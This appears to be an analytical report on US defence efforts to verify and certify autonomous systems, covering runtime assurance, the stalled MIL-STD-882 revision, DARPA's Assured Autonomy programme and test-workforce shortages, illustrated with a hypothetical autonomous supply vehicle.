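The Department of Defense's laboratories, research agencies and research officials, known collectively as the science and technology community, coordinate their work on autonomy through the Autonomy Community of Interest. According to slides in the NDIA archive, this group examines research spending, looks for gaps and brings scientists and engineers together with acquisition staff. One of its technical areas is testing, where the department says the aim is to develop new techniques for problems such as unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour and the explosion in the number of possible states.

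The phrase "trust based validation" may have come from this community. The Department of Defense's undated page *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification* calls for methods to establish "certifiable trust" in autonomy, and warns that without them only relatively low levels of autonomy can be certified. Clark, Kearns and colleagues call quantifying trust and turning it into a certification argument a "daunting task" in *Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration*. The similar wording suggests a common origin but doesn't prove one. In both texts, verification has to justify trust, which favours reading the phrase as evidence that a function deserves reliance rather than as a measure of how operators feel about it.

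The G-48 system safety committee of SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, maintains GEIA-STD-0010, a civilian counterpart to MIL-STD-882. SAE intends buyers to use the current revision, 0010A, in solicitations for complex systems and to add their own safety requirements.

A joint government and industry team prepared the 2000 edition of the military standard, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000). Since 2021, however, a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group has been responsible for revising the standard. The membership chart in DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) lists the services, Pentagon offices and specialist military groups, but not G-48. Companies can take part in a separate System Safety Roundtable, according to the Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering*.

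### From a laboratory result to a contract

A new method should pass through five steps before a contract requires it, and each step needs different evidence. Runtime assurance, in which a verified monitor and backup protect against a complex function's errors, has moved further through these steps than most methods.

| Step | Evidence needed to move on | How far runtime assurance has come |
|---|---|---|
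| Research result | Another team reproduces it, and its assumptions are explicit | Simplex architecture, 1998 |
| Shared test problem | It works on cases its developers haven't seen | Research demonstrations with learned functions |
| Trial beside the old method | It catches dangers the old method misses, at a known cost | In F-16s since 2014, but protecting against a pilot's mistakes |
| Published guidance | Different safety offices reach the same decision from the same evidence | ASTM in 2017 and 2021, Pentagon guide in 2021 |
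| Contractual standard | There is a document to deliver, a pass mark and a named authority | Binding if a contract names ASTM's practice; no such requirement in MIL-STD-882E |

ASTM's first edition came 19 years after the simplex proposal. The steps were also out of order, because guidance was available before anyone had compared the method with the usual safety process on a learned function.

For the supply vehicle, the research result could be a simulation in which the monitor always stops the vehicle in time. Its assumptions would include the braking deceleration, the sensor delay and the height of the smallest obstacle. A shared test problem would then give several teams the same vehicle model, with hidden cases such as wet ground, mud on both sensors and people lying down. A monitor tuned to the published cases might fail on the hidden ones.

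Programmes are most likely to skip the third step, because it costs extra and delivers nothing to the troops. Suppose an independent team plants 40 faults in the vehicle. The usual checks find 24 of them before release, and the monitor brings the vehicle to a safe stop for 32. If 21 faults are in both groups, the monitor handles 11 that the usual checks miss, and the usual checks find 3 that the monitor can't handle. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time, so even a test with 40 faults would fall just short of the usual 5% significance threshold.

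The nature of the three faults also matters. If one is a wrong braking value in the monitor's own rule, which a reviewer can find by reading the code, the trial would support adding the monitor to the old tasks but not replacing them. The trial would also need to count needless stops and staff hours. People other than the inventors should apply the method, because a method that works only for its inventors isn't ready for a small programme office.

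The STPA of the neural-network aircraft comes close to such a trial, because it found problems that the mandatory processes had missed. But it doesn't show what STPA would have missed on its own.

A simple test of the guidance would be to send the same evidence file to ten safety offices. If six accept the risk and four refuse, the guidance still leaves too much to individual judgment.

### What the research programmes produced

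Clark and colleagues' year-long study at the Air Force Research Laboratory aimed to sort the challenges of certifying safety-critical autonomous systems into three to six areas and list approaches for each. The results were meant to inform the laboratory's strategy and the Pentagon's research on testing autonomy. They were useful for deciding what to fund, but a safety office can't apply a list of research areas to a vehicle.

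The Community of Interest's testing group followed with the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015). Its five goals were to improve tools for writing and checking requirements, produce evidence during design, accumulate evidence from research through operational testing, predict and recover from bad behaviour at run time, and make assurance arguments reusable. These goals match the supply vehicle's problems well. For example, if evidence accumulated, nobody would have to repeat the braking measurements each time the vehicle moved to another test organisation.

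*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Kearns, 2018) presented the community's hard problems and recent achievements in March 2018, during the strategy's final year. Kris Kearns, who had worked on the Air Force study, was leading the community by then. That same year, the team revising the safety guide still considered techniques for reducing AI risks immature, and Alex added that rapid acquisition made the difficulties worse. Runtime assurance later appeared in Pentagon guidance, but it was already 17 years old when the strategy came out, so this is weak evidence that the strategy helped advance it.

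The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, went further with its Assured Autonomy programme. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, current approaches assume that a system stops learning once it is deployed. The programme instead proposed "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional safety case at design time, then monitor and update it as the system and its surroundings change.

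Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota on technologies including formal verification of learned components, monitors generated from specifications, and assurance cases that a computer can check. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes monitors written in Copilot, a language that the company created with NASA. If a design assumption no longer holds, the software reassesses the level of assurance and either tells the user or changes its behaviour. The supply vehicle, for example, could slow down when its tracks begin to slip, because its braking distance was based on a dry road.

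After 18 months of the programme, DARPA (2020) reported that research teams had built their tools into a small number of demonstration systems and tried them on defence-related problems. GPS Daily's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* reproduces the release, which highlights air, land and underwater demonstrations. Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center led the evaluations. This corresponds to the second step on the path, and it was sensible for large contractors and an Army centre to evaluate the tools, since they might later use them. But DARPA claimed only "early signs of progress".

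*Assured Autonomy* (2022), from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), summarises the programme's goal. None of these accounts names an acquisition programme that used one of the methods to obtain a safety approval. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that the methods worked in demonstrations, but does not establish whether any of them reached a weapon or vehicle in service.

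Autonomous machines are easier to hand over to the military than methods for verifying them. In March 2026, DARPA announced the transfer to the Army of an autonomous flight system installed in an experimental Black Hawk helicopter (DARPA, 2026). There was a signed agreement and a project office to receive the aircraft. A verification method has no natural recipient. A project office may try it once, but has little reason to pay for the comparison that would let other offices use it.

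Published standards can partly make up for this, because a company can work towards one before any customer requires it. Logan (2025) describes an internal project at the drone software company Shield AI to build runtime assurance with several monitors, following ASTM's 2021 practice. This is a vendor's description of its own product, so it shows interest in the method but is weak evidence of how well the monitors work.

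### The unfinished revision of MIL-STD-882

The Air Force drafted MIL-STD-882F, a successor to the standard, in January 2021. Its cover letter, quoted in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft brought AI into the software process and defined some tasks for contractors. It did not settle when a programme must do them, because the AI criticality matrix and index that would have determined how much work a learned detector needs were unfinished.

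A month later, the Pentagon decided to set up the joint working group and reconsidered whether to have a military standard at all. Federal agencies must use outside standards where this is lawful and practical. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes how the group identified 31 candidates and drew up ten essential elements that any replacement had to meet. Only SAE's GEIA-STD-0010A, which G-48 maintains, looked viable.

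The working group rejected the SAE standard in December 2022. On safety, it objected that the standard had no mandatory risk matrix, too little on hazard tracking, and no requirement to get a risk approved before exposing people to it. Other objections concerned contracts and ownership, such as the lack of binding language and the need to buy copies. The rejection was a setback for the second suggestion in the 2018 footnote, though G-48 could still supply text for a new edition.

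The ten elements are criteria for whether a document would fit the Pentagon's process. None of them concerns whether a standard covers AI or requires evidence that projects using it have fewer accidents. The criteria are reasonable for replacing a standard that everyone already uses, but a new method for learned functions could meet all ten without anyone having shown that it works.

The work then slowed. In March 2023 the group received orders to ask standards bodies whether they could write or adapt something suitable. A final draft of that request was ready in June 2023, but in October 2024 DeLuca and Vega still listed it as "to be released". The group also started a gap analysis of the existing standard in May 2023, which it expected to take two to three months. By October 2024 it had found 62 gaps and was discussing them in six meetings. If the working group recommended a revision and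 its superiors approved, the Air Force would publish 882F in increments and then decide what to put in 882G, and either version could include AI guidance.

One change to MIL-STD-882E was made quickly. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which required an update to the standard by the end of September 2023. The Air Force completed its draft in June and published Change 1 on 27 September. The change defines civilian harm and adds related requirements to those a programme must identify and pass on to its suppliers. It also puts the standard's general section into binding language. The firm deadline from senior leadership clearly helped, but the people working on AI have a harder task, because they would have to write a criticality matrix, which nobody has finished, as well as a definition.

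MIL-STD-882E was still in force in 2026. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement for the Arnold test complex, cited it on 1 May, and GlobalSpec lists 882E Change 1 as the most current version. No 882F had appeared publicly by late 2026, nearly six years after its first draft. The 2012 edition has now lasted fourteen years, compared with seven for the 1993 edition and twelve for the 2000 edition.

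Other military documents show that a major update need not take this long once work begins. Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026) reports that the new airworthiness handbook took three years. The handbook separates the checks a programme must complete before flight testing from those that can come later, a division that would also suit task-based certification. The Defense Standardization Program Office (2026) lists a revision of its procedures for preparing defence standards among the matters to watch.

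### Different clocks

Verification research moves more slowly than the technology it is supposed to check. Signe Redfield of the Naval Research Laboratory helped found an international committee of robotics researchers on the subject. Redfield reports in *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems* that researchers identified 26 challenges in 2014 and then added new ones faster than they solved the old ones. After five years, the group had dealt with only a fraction of the list. The additions included deep learning, which the supply vehicle's detector uses. One open question was whether anyone can replace an algorithm and prove that theChange adds no new failure modes without repeating the whole verification. The vehicle's monthly updates depend on being able to do this.

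Redfield also compares the conditions in which different groups use robots:

| | Research | Industry | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating time | About 2 hours | Days to months | Hours to months |
| Variation in surroundings | Moderate | Low | High |
| Changes to the system | Frequent | Never | Intermittent |
| Acceptable failures | Frequent | Few | Very few |
| Consequences of a mistake | Negligible | Expensive | Catastrophic |

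A laboratory result may not carry over to military use. Suppose a laboratory completes 50 two-hour runs, or 100 hours, without a failure. At 95% confidence, that is too little testing to rule out a failure rate so high that fewer than one robot in a hundred would complete a week-long mission without a failure. Methods proven in factories don't solve this problem either, because a factory can keep its surroundings and software the same.

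Acquisition schedules are getting shorter. On its page about testing, the Department of Defense expected armed forces to field unmanned aircraft in months instead of years, and wanted testing to continue throughout development and use. The stated primary objective of George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide* is to support a Pentagon memorandum on fielding weapons faster. A programme that plans to deliver in nine months can't wait for a five-year research project, but it can produce test data for one if the researchers are involved from the start.

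### Data and ranges

Researchers need records of real failures to improve their methods. Green lists several obstacles, including data that are hard to obtain, secrecy classifications and strict handling rules. For the supply vehicle, the most useful recordings would show the detector missing a soldier. They would also show an enemy how to hide from the detector, and the contractor may regard them as its property.

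A shared test problem can avoid some of these difficulties. The government could keep the real recordings, run each team's software on them in a secure facility and return only scores and general descriptions of the errors. Researchers would learn less from a score than from an image, but they could compare methods on the same failures.

Incident reports could provide more data. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes a draft programme under which Pentagon and contractor staff would report AI incidents. These would include cases where an AI system could foreseeably cause unintended harm or operates outside approved guardrails. If the detector steers the vehicle towards a soldier and the monitor stops it, this seems to fit the first description even though nobody is hurt. Researchers would also need the number of trips to calculate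 a rate, because ten such stops in 1,000 trips are far worse than ten in 100,000.

Limited time on test ranges restricts how much evidence a programme can collect itself. Repeating the supply vehicle's 900 staged encounters in grassland, snow and desert, by day and by night, would take 5,400 encounters, or about 113 eight-hour days with one vehicle. A programme that gets a range for ten working days at a time would need twelve bookings, some in a particular season. Getting permission can also take time. According to the Pentagon's testing page, public fear of unmanned aircraft has made it difficult to get proper tests approved.

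### Too few people who understand both safety and AI

In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that testers needed new skills in robotics and AI, and Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) used the board's report to introduce the research community's plans. The Air Force study also included the question of what education the test workforce would need. But in 2023 Green still listed a lack of understanding of AI among the problems facing system safety staff, although the Pentagon had by then developed AI course material for them. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), by a task force of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), named safety assurance and workforce development as the field's two most critical gaps.

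These are expert judgments, and none includes a count of the qualified testers the Pentagon has or needs. The number of testers could have grown since 2012 while demand grew faster. The shortage affects which tests are run as well as how many. A safety engineer who doesn't know that a neural network can learn the background of its training photographs may never ask for a test with a dummy in unfamiliar grass.

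In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. His memorandum cited an internal review that found the office performed redundant and non-essential functions beyond those required by law, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. In 2026 it also asked for a two-thirds cut to the office's budget.

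The staff numbers alone don't show that tests have become worse. The services run most operational tests themselves and the office oversees them, so removing duplicated work could in principle save money without losing evidence. To judge the effect, an outsider would need to know how many programmes the office still reviews in detail, how often it rejects a test plan, and whether more faults now appear after fielding, which may take years to become clear.

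For new methods, the risk is that staff will put legally required reports on major programmes first and may stop following research programmes such as Assured Autonomy. The cuts came five months after the Pentagon issued its manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, when service testers were likely to need help applying it. The Senate committee's proposal to make the office check systems against adaptive adversaries would add work that also requires specialists.

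### Waiting for proof or publishing early

There are good reasons to keep unproven methods out of binding standards. MIL-STD-882 changes so slowly that a mistake could stay in contracts for a decade. Contractors would build tools and train staff around the flawed method, and then have a reason to defend it. A weak method can also do more harm than none. If a programme could use an unproven reliance test to lower the detector's risk from High to Serious, a less senior official could accept the risk, even though the missing evidence was supposed to trigger more scrutiny.

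Waiting also has a drawback, because programmes keep fielding autonomous functions in the meantime. Each programme devises its own tests, which makes the results hard to combine. If five programmes each completed 900 encounters without a failure, using the same monitor, conditions and definition of a failure, their combined 4,500 encounters could support a failure rate below one in 1,500. If each programme defined failure differently, the results could support only five separate claims of a rate below one in 300.

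Researchers lean towards trying methods in the field. According to the Pentagon's testing page, hidden assumptions probably cause more problems than anything in the explicit claims, and more field work is needed to find them. The helicopter trials support this, since no formal analysis of the landing requirements had predicted the trouble with sandbags. Alex also cites the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) to show that policy on autonomous systems needs a "dynamic approach". However, provisional rules tend to become permanent, especially when there is no funding to check whether they work.

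Provisional guidance seems the better choice, as long as it requires programmes to collect evidence but doesn't yet let them claim credit for it. The Pentagon could ask every programme with a learned safety function to run a monitor trial or a reliance test alongside the existing tasks, record the results in a common format and share them with a named office. The existing process would still set the risk rating. Each method would have an expiry date, by which the office would have to publish its comparison with the existing tasks and recommend keeping, changing or dropping the method.

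The software safety authorities' companion guide to MIL-STD-882E is already a suitable place for such guidance, and they can update it without revising the standard itself. But slides in the NDIA archive describe how hard it is to get buyers and developers to turn the standard's objectives and the handbook's advice into requirements. The supply vehicle's programme office would therefore have to write the trial, the data format and the researchers' access into its contract before the supplier starts training the detector.
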